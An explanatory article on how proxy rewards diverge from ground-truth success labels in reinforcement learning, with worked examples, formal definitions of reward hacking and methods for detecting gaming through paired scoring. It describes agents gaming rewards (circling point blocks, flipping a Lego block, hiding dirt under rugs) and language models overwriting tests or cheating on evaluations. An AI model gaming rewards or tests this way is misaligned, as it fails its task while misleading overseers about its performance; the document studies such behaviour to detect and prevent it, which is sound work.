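# Ground-truth success labels and proxy rewards in evaluating reinforcement learning agents

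## The proxy reward and the success label of an episode

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used this method to train agents to play Go and Atari games, fly helicopters and control robot arms. The reward is usually a proxy for what the engineer wants that a computer can calculate easily, and an agent can learn to earn it without doing the job. An evaluator can check for this by scoring the same test runs again with a direct test of whether the agent did the job.

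Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) describe the standard set-up in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints and the positions of the objects on the table. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The policy, now usually a neural network, maps states to actions. One run of the policy from start to end is an episode, or rollout, and often only a time limit ends it. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to increase its expected return.

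Much of this happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm and the objects would move. Learning takes many attempts. In *Support2Sim* (2026), a project that rebuilds real scenes in simulation, each training run took about three million steps. A simulator also stores the exact position of every object, so an evaluator can write a rule that uses those positions to label the episode a success or failure.

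An episode can have two scores. The proxy reward is the score the designer uses to train or select the agent. The ground-truth score is the one the evaluator accepts as measuring what the designer wanted. It is called a true reward if it comes in degrees and a success label if it is yes or no. Computing both scores on the same episodes is called paired scoring.

Small choices in how a success label is defined can change whether an episode counts as a success. *Meta-World* (2019), a collection of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, gives each task its own success metric because the reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is. The metric is usually the distance between the object and its goal. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) keeps Meta-World's original convention and counts an episode as a success if the object comes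 close enough at any moment. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts it as a success only if the condition holds at the last step. A robot that knocks a block across the target and off the table therefore succeeds only under the first rule. A rule can also be clearly wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a checker that reports success when the robot lifts a bottle 3 cm without shaking it, although that does not satisfy the instruction.

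### Why designers train on a proxy

If a program can compute the success label, the designer could reward the agent with 1 for success and 0 otherwise. But an untrained agent that never succeeds gets 0 on every attempt, so it has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which the agent flips one bit of an n-bit string at a time and receives −1 per step until the string matches a target. At n = 40 there are about a trillion possible strings. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, solved the problem only up to n = 13. On three simulated robot tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and lifting a box to a point in the air), their basic learning algorithm solved none with a success-only reward.

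Even when an agent sometimes succeeds, a single reward at the end of the episode does not show which actions helped. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still counts this as a main obstacle to training robots. The usual remedy is a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress. *Support2Sim* has both a dense and a sparse reward for the same tasks. The dense reward rises as the arm approaches the object, aligns with it, grasps it, lifts it, carries it over the goal and releases it. The sparse reward is 1 if the task is complete at the final step and 0 otherwise.

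Dense proxy rewards meet a practical need, but agents can sometimes learn without them. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) replayed each failed episode as if the goal had been wherever the object ended up, so that the failure became an example of how to reach that place. With this method, the success-only reward was enough for all three robot tasks. Simple distance-based rewards failed on all three, with or without the method. The researchers blamed a "huge discrepancy" between the shaped reward and the success condition, and noted that penalties for moving the box the wrong way could teach an agent never to touch it. Those rewards were crude. With the more careful ones in *Meta-World+* (2025), a standard algorithm reaches roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

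Elsewhere the designer has no success signal to train on, or only an approximate one. A robot outside a simulator has camera images but not exact positions, so *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) computes a proxy reward from the raw observations. In software engineering, the goal is a correct fix for a reported bug, and the reward comes from hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that passing these tests only approximates a correct fix. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) takes the general view that a designer's real preferences are too complex to write down exactly, which would make every coded reward a proxy. An evaluator may still be able to judge the result. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues observe in *Specification gaming* (2020) that it is often easier to tell whether an outcome has come about than to specify it in advance.

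### Two meanings of "environment reward"

Researchers use the phrase "environment reward" for both the proxy reward and the success label. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) uses it for a handcrafted formula that an agent can exploit. On Meta-World's door-opening task, the method under study achieved the highest return but a relatively low success rate, which the paper attributes to an imprecise reward function. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) treats the environment's reward as the ground truth and measures how far a learned reward departs from it. Fang and colleagues use "sparse environment reward" for the simulator's success signal, to which they add a learned progress score. Whether a high environment reward means that an agent did the task therefore depends on how the paper uses the phrase.

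The terms "proxy reward" and "ground-truth score" avoid this because they describe a score by its purpose rather than its source. The same number can serve either purpose. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses Meta-World's success verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false, directly as the reward, so the two scores coincide in training and comparing them would reveal little. *SOLE-R1* (2026) keeps them separate by computing success from ground-truth signals that the agent never observes while it learns.

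### Hovering beside the block

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to a target. The designer wants the arm to find the block first, so each step gives a reward of up to 1 point, which increases as the gripper gets closer to the block. When the block reaches the target, the episode ends and the arm gets a bonus of 10 points. The time limit is 100 steps, and there is no discounting.

In episode A, the gripper hovers beside the block for all 100 steps and earns 0.9 points a step, for a return of 90. The block never moves. In episode B, the arm pushes the block to the goal in 40 steps, averaging 0.7 points a step because the gripper has to travel and reposition. Its return is 28, or 38 with the bonus. Maximising return therefore favours A, but the success label is failure for A and success for B.

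The obvious fix is a larger bonus, and how large it must be depends on the time limit. With a bonus of 100 points, B earns 128, more than the 90 earned by hovering for 100 steps. If someone doubles the time limit, perhaps to give a slow arm a fairer chance, hovering earns 180 and beats B. In general, the bonus must exceed 0.9T − 28, where T is the time limit in steps. That is 62 points for 100 steps and 152 for 200. Changing the time limit can therefore change which behaviour earns more reward, even though the reward formula and the success labels stay the same.

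If rewards are discounted at γ = 0.98, the value Andrychowicz and colleagues used, hovering is worth at most 0.9 / (1 − 0.98) = 45 points however long it lasts. Episode B with the bonus of 100 is worth about 65, so doubling the time limit no longer puts hovering ahead. With the bonus of 10, B is worth about 24 and 100 steps of hovering about 39, so hovering still scores higher.

A better fix is to reward the *change* in nearness from one step to the next, so that a gripper gets no further reward for waiting once it has arrived. This is potential-based shaping, which uses a reward of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where s and s′ are the states before and after an action and φ is any score of a state. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and Osei (2026) relies on this result in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation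 in a Cleaning Gridworld*. Other rewards for progress don't have this guarantee. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game, Coast Runners, in which the agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the track and ended up circling the same few blocks without finishing the race.

Standard simulators contain tasks similar to the invented one. In Farama's *Pusher*, an arm must move a cylinder to a goal. The reward subtracts the cylinder's distance from the goal, half the fingertip's distance from the cylinder, and a small penalty for large torques. Every term is a penalty and every episode runs its full 100 steps by default, so the arm loses no reward by getting the cylinder to the goal early. However, an arm that goes to the cylinder and stops there still scores higher than one that uses the same effort to stay away. Farama's *Push* has two alternative rewards for the same block-pushing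 task. One is 0 at each step when the block is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise, and the other is minus the block's distance from the target at each step. Neither depends on the gripper's position, so the arm isn't rewarded for hovering near the block, but the reward also doesn't guide it there.

### Four kinds of episode

Splitting episodes by proxy reward and by success gives four cells.

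| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **High proxy reward** | Competence: the agent did the task and the reward paid for it | Possible gaming: the agent collected the reward without doing the task |
| **Low proxy reward** | Success that the proxy fails to credit | Lack of skill |

When the bonus is 10, episode A belongs in the top right cell and episode B in the bottom left. An episode in which the arm waves far from the block belongs in the bottom right.

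The top right cell is labeled only "possible" gaming because it also includes other kinds of episodes. A block that stops 6 cm from a target with a 5 cm tolerance has failed, but the agent hasn't exploited anything. The success rule may also have rejected a good push. Someone has to look at the episode or run a further test to tell whether it was gaming. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses such a test on language models, counting a response as hacking if it earns the proxy reward while a loophole exists and fails once the loophole is gone, for instance when a hint in the prompt gives a wrong answer.

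*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates gaming caused by flawed rewards from gaming caused by environments with too few constraints, where the scoring is reasonable but the agent finds a bug. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Krakovna and colleagues describe an example of each. An agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. The designer has to fix the reward in the first case and the simulator in the second.

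Successful episodes with a low proxy reward get less attention, but they are a sign that the reward itself may be flawed. Training pushes the policy away from behavior that scores badly, so if pushing the block to the goal earns less reward than hovering, the agent will unlearn pushing. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* treats the two kinds of disagreement as false positives and false negatives of the proxy, and compares how much each harms learning.

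The evaluator must choose the cut-off between "high" and "low"; one natural choice is the return of a policy already known to behave acceptably. The same cut-off must not also define success, because the top right and bottom left cells would then always be empty and the evaluation could never detect gaming. Researchers sometimes do label an episode successful because its return passed a threshold. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) classes such a label as a proxy success criterion that may differ from the real objective.

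A small test by Osei shows that a proxy reward can fail to distinguish success from failure. In a simulated room with four patches of dirt, a sensor awards points for every square that does not look dirty. One hand-written policy covered the dirt with rugs, and another carried it to a bin. Over 20 random layouts, their proxy rewards averaged 24.0 and 23.9. The true reward, which counts patches actually disposed of, averaged 0 for the first policy and 3.6 for the second.

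### What "reward hacking" refers to

Gaming is commonly called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Formal definitions are narrower and differ from one another. Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing "reward hacking" describes.

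An online essay, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, argues that people use the term for two phenomena. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" occurs when an agent, during training, scores highly on its reward by a strategy its developers would have preferred not to reward. Nobody can diagnose this from behaviour alone, because it depends on which reward the training used. "Task gaming" is behaviour in which a model cheats on a task set in words, for example by overwriting the tests its code has to pass. The two often occur together, but a chatbot can learn flattery from a faulty reward without cheating on any task, and a model can learn to cheat from documents that describe cheating.

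Current research uses the term "reward hacking" in both senses. *SimHack* (2026) tracks the share of hacking episodes at each step of a training run. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models that have finished training files and tools, and tests whether they exploit the grading system. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the broad sense but points out that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. It interprets cheating on these tests as a habit from training. In the discussion under *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, the essay's author replies that this is one plausible cause among several. The essay concedes that the distinction nearly disappears for a model that pursues reward for its own sake, since such a model would treat training as one more task to cheat on.

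The distinction is usually easy to keep for simulated agents, because the evaluator has the training reward and can compute it on the test episodes. If the evaluator has only a benchmark score that the agent never trained on, a high score on a failed task is evidence of task gaming, but the evaluator still does not know what training rewarded.

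## What can be proved about proxies and true rewards

Proofs about proxy rewards start from a different way of writing a policy's expected return. Instead of adding up rewards episode by episode, one can count how often the policy takes each action in each state and multiply each count by the reward for that action. The counts, with later visits discounted, are the policy's occupancy measure, μ. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, scale the counts so that they add up to 1, and write the expected return of a policy π under a reward function R as

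J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. The policy determines μ, and the designer chooses R. Replacing the proxy reward with the true reward changes the weights in this sum but not the counts.

A success label also fits this form. The evaluator gives a true reward of 1 on the step that decides success and 0 on every other step, so a higher success rate means a higher return (with discounting, late successes count for less). The state must contain whatever the label depends on. For example, if an episode counts as a success when the block touches the target at any moment, the state must include whether that has already happened.

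Consider an agent that makes one choice per episode, from three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: do the task | 10 | 1 |
| Loop: circle a spot that pays points | 14 | 0 |
| Idle: do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A policy here consists of three probabilities, which are also its occupancy measure. A policy that does the task in 70% of episodes, loops in 5% and idles in 25% has an expected proxy return of 7.7 and an expected true return of 0.7.

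### When no change of policy can be a hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy from π to π′ raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. A change that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged does not make the pair hackable. In the example, switching from the intended behaviour to the loop raises the proxy return by 4 and lowers the true return by 1, so the pair is hackable.

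Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two clean. When all rooms are worth the same, the proxy can safely omit some as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single room it includes.

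Two kinds of unhackable pair are of little use to a designer. In the first, at least one reward is *trivial*, which means it gives every policy the same return. In the second, the rewards are *equivalent*, which means they put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are no other unhackable pairs if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any policy that chooses its actions with some set of probabilities. If neither reward is trivial, the proxy is therefore hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

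The proof relies on return being linear in the occupancy measure. The policies in the example correspond to points in a triangle whose corners are always doing the task, always looping and always idling. Policies with equal proxy return lie on parallel straight lines across the triangle, and so do policies with equal true return. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, a small step from any point inside the triangle can raise proxy return and lower true return. To rule out such a step, the two sets must run in the same direction and both returns must increase towards the same side, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically. For larger environments, Skalse and colleagues first show that a small neighbourhood of policies corresponds to a small neighbourhood of occupancy measures, so every such step ends at a real policy. Ruling out these steps therefore requires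 the rewards to rank policies identically inside that neighbourhood, and linearity extends the identical ranking to all other policies.

This condition is hard to meet, as an attempt to repair the example shows. Suppose the designer cuts the loop's proxy reward from 14 to 4. The two rewards no longer conflict over the three pure behaviours, since the task now earns the most under both. But the pair is still hackable, because always looping has a proxy return of 4 and a true return of 0, while doing the task 30% of the time and otherwise idling has a proxy return of 3 and a true return of 0.3. The conflict disappears only if looping and idling earn the same proxy reward, because both have a true return of 0.

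The same reasoning applies to any success label. All policies that never succeed have a true return of 0, so an equivalent proxy must give them all the same return. A dense reward cannot meet this condition if failed episodes keep their credit for partial progress.

The theorem still holds under two restrictions meant to exclude policies that training is unlikely to produce. Skalse and colleagues consider only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible and, separately, only policies that are almost deterministic. Each set still contains a small neighbourhood in which a change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

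If the set of policies is finite, the step may land outside it. Skalse and colleagues prove that for such a set, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the reward into its negative. When the first pair of policies changes order, the two are momentarily tied, which the definition of unhackability allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a second non-trivial reward either ranks them as the first does, and is equivalent, or ranks them the opposite way, and is hackable. Even with the correction, the result shows only that an unhackable proxy exists, not that the designer has chosen it. It also doesn't cover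 the many neural-network policies that output action probabilities, which can vary continuously.

### Different scores, same ranking

Reward functions with the same optimal policies can assign very different numerical rewards. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the standard example, potential-based shaping, which adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward.

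In the earlier block-pushing example, with no discounting, φ is 2 at the start, 5 when the gripper is at the block, 8 when the block is halfway to the target, and 0 after the episode ends. Success earns 4 points of true reward.

| Episode | Added terms | Their sum | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes directly | +3, +3, −8 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Retreats once, then pushes | +3, −3, +3, +3, −8 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
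| Hovers until time runs out | +3, 0, …, 0, −5 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving. Over T steps, all the terms cancel except the first and last, leaving γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀). If the final potential is 0, the remainder is −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this preserves the order of all policies by return, not only the best ones.

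A difference between the proxy and true scores is not in itself a sign of gaming. The shaped return in the table is 2 points below the true return in every episode, without any gaming. Multiplying a reward by 10 would create a larger difference that is just as harmless. An evaluator should check whether the proxy and the ground-truth score rank two policies in opposite orders.

Shaping also avoids the problem that dense rewards have with success labels, because the arm receives credit for reaching the block when this helps learning and loses it before the episode ends. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an extra reward that depends only on the step taken must have the potential form to preserve the best policies in every environment, apart from rescaling the whole reward.

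The guarantee depends on the final potential being 0, which programmers can easily overlook. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that training usually cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. If the hovering arm still has its 5 points of potential when time runs out, its shaped return is 3, which is higher than the 2 for pushing the block to the target. Discounting reduces this error but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.98, about 13% of the final potential remains after 100 steps. Setting the potential to 0 at the time limit, a fix the paper credits to Grześ (2017), restores the ranking. But it also gives every failed episode the same return, so the agent can't tell from its returns how close it came. The paper deliberately gives up the guarantee for faster learning.

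Looking at single steps can also mislead. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), an agent crosses a grid that contains lava, and the potential is minus its distance from the goal, scaled to lie between −1 and 0. Stepping into lava ends the episode, which resets the potential to 0. Halfway to the goal, that fatal step earns 0.5 from shaping, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same discounted total whether the agent dies or arrives, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The paper's algebra also shows that logging plain sums of rewards can mislead evaluators if the agent was trained with discounting. The plain sum of the shaping terms includes an extra −(1 − γ)φ(s) for every state visited. With a negative potential, this adds a small bonus for each step spent far from the goal, so slow and wandering episodes score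 higher.

### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Most proxies in use are not equivalent to the true reward, yet training on them often helps for a while. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain how the true return can rise with the proxy return at first, then fall as the proxy return keeps rising. The title refers to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

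The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. For the three behaviours, the polytope is the triangle. Training on a proxy roughly follows the direction in which the proxy return increases fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy reward vector. If the true reward vector is less than 90° away, moving in this direction also raises the true return. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn to stay inside the polytope, and the new direction may lower the true return.

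In the triangle example, a policy that picks each behaviour a third of the time has a proxy return of 8 and a true return of 0.33. The two arrows are about 76° apart. In the first stage, the steepest path for the proxy return takes probability away from idling and gives a quarter of it to the task and three quarters to the loop, so both returns rise. When idling reaches zero, the proxy return is 12.3 and the true return is 0.42. In the second stage, the proxy return can only rise if the agent replaces the task with looping. As it does, the proxy return climbs to 14 and the true return falls to 0.

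The true return doesn't always fall. If the loop's proxy reward is 4, the path turns towards the task corner when it hits the edge, and the true return rises to 1. In larger environments the path hits many faces, and the true return can start falling at each turn. Karwowski and colleagues show that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, and argue that this makes a fall more likely the harder one optimises.

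To see how often this happens, they generated small grids, trees and random environments with random true rewards. They blended each true reward with a second random one to make proxies at various distances, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of experiments, the true return peaked and then fell. This shows that the pattern can occur without a special environment or a deliberately faulty reward, but because the rewards were random, the figure doesn't estimate how often a proxy written by an engineer will fail.

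Their stopping rule also requires knowing an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy return gained per unit of movement in the polytope falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy arrow. Beyond that point, further training would lower the return under at least one reward function within angle θ of the proxy, and that function might be the true reward.

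In the triangle, the first stretch gains 10.2 points of proxy return per unit of distance, and the stretch along the edge gains 2.8. With θ at the correct 76°, the threshold is 9.9, so training stops at the edge with a true return of 0.42, out of a possible 1. Someone who believed the proxy was accurate to within 15° would set the threshold at 2.6 and continue until the true return was 0. In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ directly where there is an expensive way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement. Using the rule therefore still requires some scoring by the true standard, unless the designer can bound the angle from how the proxy was made.

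*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designer specifies the proxy with an astronomical amount of information. It also proves that, however little information the designer supplies, some proxy improves on present-day performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

### Hacking relative to a base policy

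Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition of reward hacking that covers only reasonable proxies and states how bad the outcome must be. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward will do terribly, but that isn't what people mean by hacking a proxy, because that reward was never a plausible stand-in. A mediocre result is not necessarily a hack either.

Proxies and reward hacking can both be defined relative to a base policy b, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator. A reward function P is a proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that b visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for P has a lower true return than b (J(π, R) < J(b, R)). P is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true return than b.

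Let b be the base policy, which does the task 70% of the time, loops 5% and idles 25%. Under b, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 4.53 and the true reward has one of 0.46. Their covariance is 1.61, so their correlation is about 0.78. Yet the policy that maximises the proxy always loops, and its true return is 0, compared with 0.7 for b. The correlation is high because b rarely loops. It mostly does the task or idles, and the proxy separates these two perfectly.

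For any policy π that does only things b sometimes does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

[J(π, R) − J(b, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × ( [J(π, P) − J(b, P)] / σ_P − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

The left side is the improvement in true return over the base policy b, and the right side is the improvement in proxy return minus a penalty for behaving differently from b. σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under b. The χ² divergence measures how much π's occupancy measure differs from b's. It is the sum of the squared entries of π's occupancy measure, each divided by b's corresponding entry, minus 1. It is 0 if the two measures are equal and large if π often does what b rarely does. The proof splits the proxy reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder, then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound how much proxy return π can gain from the remainder.

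The bound gives these guarantees in the example:

| Policy (task / loop / idle) | Proxy return | χ² | Guaranteed true return | Actual true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 70 / 5 / 25 | 7.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always the task | 10 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Always the loop | 14 | 19 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Best after the penalty: 89 / 11 / 0 | 10.4 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training on the proxy return minus the penalty, which produces the policy in the last row. This policy loops about twice as often as the base policy, but it is much better overall because it has stopped idling and mostly does the task. The penalty keeps the true return above the base policy's but doesn't remove the flaw in the reward.

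Companies that train chatbots usually penalise changes in action probabilities rather than in the occupancy measure. Over a long episode, a small change in what an agent does at each step can lead to quite different states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for this reason, almost no type of penalty on action probabilities can give a comparable guarantee. They support the theory with experiments, including simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing.

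The guarantee has its own limits. Sometimes no policy can raise the right-hand side above zero, even though a better policy exists, and then the method only prevents harm. More seriously, the correlation reflects only what the base policy does. If the base policy does the task 75% of the time, idles 25% of the time and never loops, the correlation between the two rewards is 1, but the policy that maximises the proxy still always loops. The bound does not apply to that policy, because the base policy never loops. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) stresses the same gap and calls the method's guarantee weak against a proxy chosen to do as much damage as possible. To calculate r, an evaluator also needs true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and that sample may contain no loops even if the base policy occasionally loops.

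### Where the definitions disagree

In the repaired example, where the loop's proxy reward is cut to 4, the pair of rewards is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition because of the mixed policies. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the proxy isn't hackable, because the policy that maximises it always does the task. The second result is more useful to someone who expects training to succeed, but the first is a warning for anyone who expects it to stop partway, since the agent may settle on a policy with a higher proxy return and a lower success rate than one it had before.

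The base-policy definition can exclude a safe reward, although *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it the less strict of the two. For example, if the base policy in the block-pushing table always pushes directly, its three steps earn shaped rewards of +3, +3 and −4, where the −4 is the 4 points for success minus the 8 points of potential. The true rewards are 0, 0 and 4. The correlation between the two is −1, so the shaped reward doesn't qualify as a proxy, even though it ranks every policy correctly. This happens because the definition compares rewards step by step, and shaping moves reward between steps. Laidlaw and colleagues also describe unhackability as requiring the true reward "up to scaling", which is too narrow because it leaves out shaped rewards that are equivalent to the true reward.

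Whether an agent counts as hacking can depend on the base policy. Suppose now that looping has a true reward of 0.2. An agent that always loops doubles the true return of a base policy that does the task 10% of the time and otherwise idles, so it is not hacking relative to that policy. Relative to the 70/5/25 policy, the same agent is hacking. A weak base policy can therefore hide that an agent earns its points in a way nobody intended.

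Read literally, the definition also counts some ordinary training failures as hacking. If training on the proxy breaks down and the agent only idles, its true return and proxy return are both below the base policy's, with the proxy return falling from 7.7 to 0. An evaluator who sees only the true return cannot tell this agent apart from the one that loops.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". Because it treats the two rewards symmetrically, a pair is hackable even if the only conflict involves an excellent policy that has a low proxy return and that training would never find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues further that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to determine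 whether the resulting policy does good or harm.

Karwowski and colleagues' measure has the opposite weakness. It records a fall in true return as optimisation increases, so it does not detect an agent whose true return levels off early at a mediocre value.

### The starting policy and the learning algorithm

The definitions leave out how an agent gets from one policy to another. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies this for policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reinforcement learning. It treats a whole answer as one action and proves that the same mistake in a proxy reward can do harm, do nothing or help, depending on where training starts.

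In the simplest version of their setting, the agent has a score for each output, and a higher score makes the output more likely. Training changes each score at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its advantage, which is its proxy reward minus the current average. Under the 70/5/25 policy, the average reward across the three behaviours starts at 7.7. The task's score initially grows at 0.7 × 2.3 = 1.61 and the loop's at 0.05 × 6.3 = 0.32, so training at first mostly strengthens the intended behaviour. Once the average passes 10, the task earns less than the average and its score falls, while the loop's continues to rise. If the three behaviours are equally likely at the start, the loop's score already grows three times as fast as the task's.

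If the loop is rare enough at the start of training, its inflated reward makes almost no difference. Shang and colleagues prove that a reward error confined to initially improbable outputs changes the trained policy only slightly over a given training time, even when the algorithm uses exact gradients and so doesn't need to sample those outputs. The outputs must be rarer for this to hold over longer training. Giving too low a reward to an output that was already below average is usually harmless too, because training makes such outputs less likely anyway.

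An error in the proxy helps when it keeps the agent from settling on a mediocre solution. Suppose the starting policy often produces a half-right answer and rarely a fully right one. Rewarding the half-right answer accurately makes the policy produce it more often, and training can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly scores the half-right answer as worthless prevents this stall, and the true return rises faster than it would under the true reward. In experiments with rule-based rewards, giving credit for partly correct answers could hurt training when the starting model was noticeably more likely to produce those than fully correct ones.

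The proofs cover a single prompt and a simple class of policies with exact gradients, so they don't carry over directly to a robot that acts for hundreds of steps. Shang and colleagues did test the idea on language models. Reward models are normally graded by how often they rank a better answer above a worse one, and every wrong ranking counts equally. When they instead weighted each mistake by how much harm it was expected to do to the particular starting model, the grades typically correlated better with the trained model's performance, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

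## What scoring the same episodes reveals that separate tests do not

An evaluator doesn't always have to score the same episodes by both rewards to detect gaming. The formal definitions of reward hacking compare expected returns, which an evaluator can estimate from any fair sample of episodes, so the proxy and true returns can come from different samples. Suppose an evaluator compares the base policy from the earlier example, which mostly does the task, with a trained policy that always loops. The evaluator scores one batch from each policy by the proxy reward and a different batch by the true reward. From the base policy to the trained one, the average proxy return rises from 7.7 to 14, and the average true return falls from 0.7 to 0. This is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and it also shows that the two rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

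Scoring the same episodes on both measures does show how many episodes earned a high proxy reward but failed, and which ones they were. A comparison of averages can miss them completely. The policy that does the task in 89% of episodes and circles for points in the other 11% beats the base policy on both average proxy reward (10.4 against 7.7) and success rate (0.89 against 0.70).

### What two separate rates leave open

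Suppose the evaluator counts an episode as passing if its proxy return reaches a threshold. In one batch, a share *a* of the episodes pass. In another batch from the same policy, a share *s* succeed at the task. Let *g* be the share of episodes that pass the threshold but fail the task, which is where gaming would appear.

Every such episode passes, so *g* is at most *a*. Every such episode fails, so *g* is at most 1 − *s*. The episodes that pass and succeed make up *a* − *g*, which is at most *s*, so *g* is at least *a* − *s*. It also can't be negative. Therefore

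max(0, a − s) ≤ g ≤ min(a, 1 − s).

If 60% of episodes pass and 60% succeed, *g* can be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If 80% pass and 60% succeed, *g* can be anywhere from 20% to 40%. These counts for 100 episodes show that both ends of each range are possible.

| Rates (pass / succeed) | Pass and succeed | Pass and fail | Miss threshold, succeed | Miss threshold, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 60, lowest *g* | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
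| 60 / 60, highest *g* | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 / 60, lowest *g* | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 / 60, highest *g* | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Larger batches don't help, because they only measure the 60% and the 80% more exactly. Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. *Bin-CE*, a tool for designing medical trials, applies them to how often two outcomes occur in the same patient. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* (Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander, 2025) uses them for the share of patients who would do well with a treatment and badly without it. No trial can observe that share directly, since nobody is both treated and untreated, but an evaluator with a simulator can give both scores to the same episode.

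We can't reliably work out *g* by assuming that passing and succeeding are independent, which would give 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% in the first case. Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues call that assumption almost always unrealistic for their two outcomes, and it is no more realistic for a proxy, because people design proxies to go up when the agent does well.

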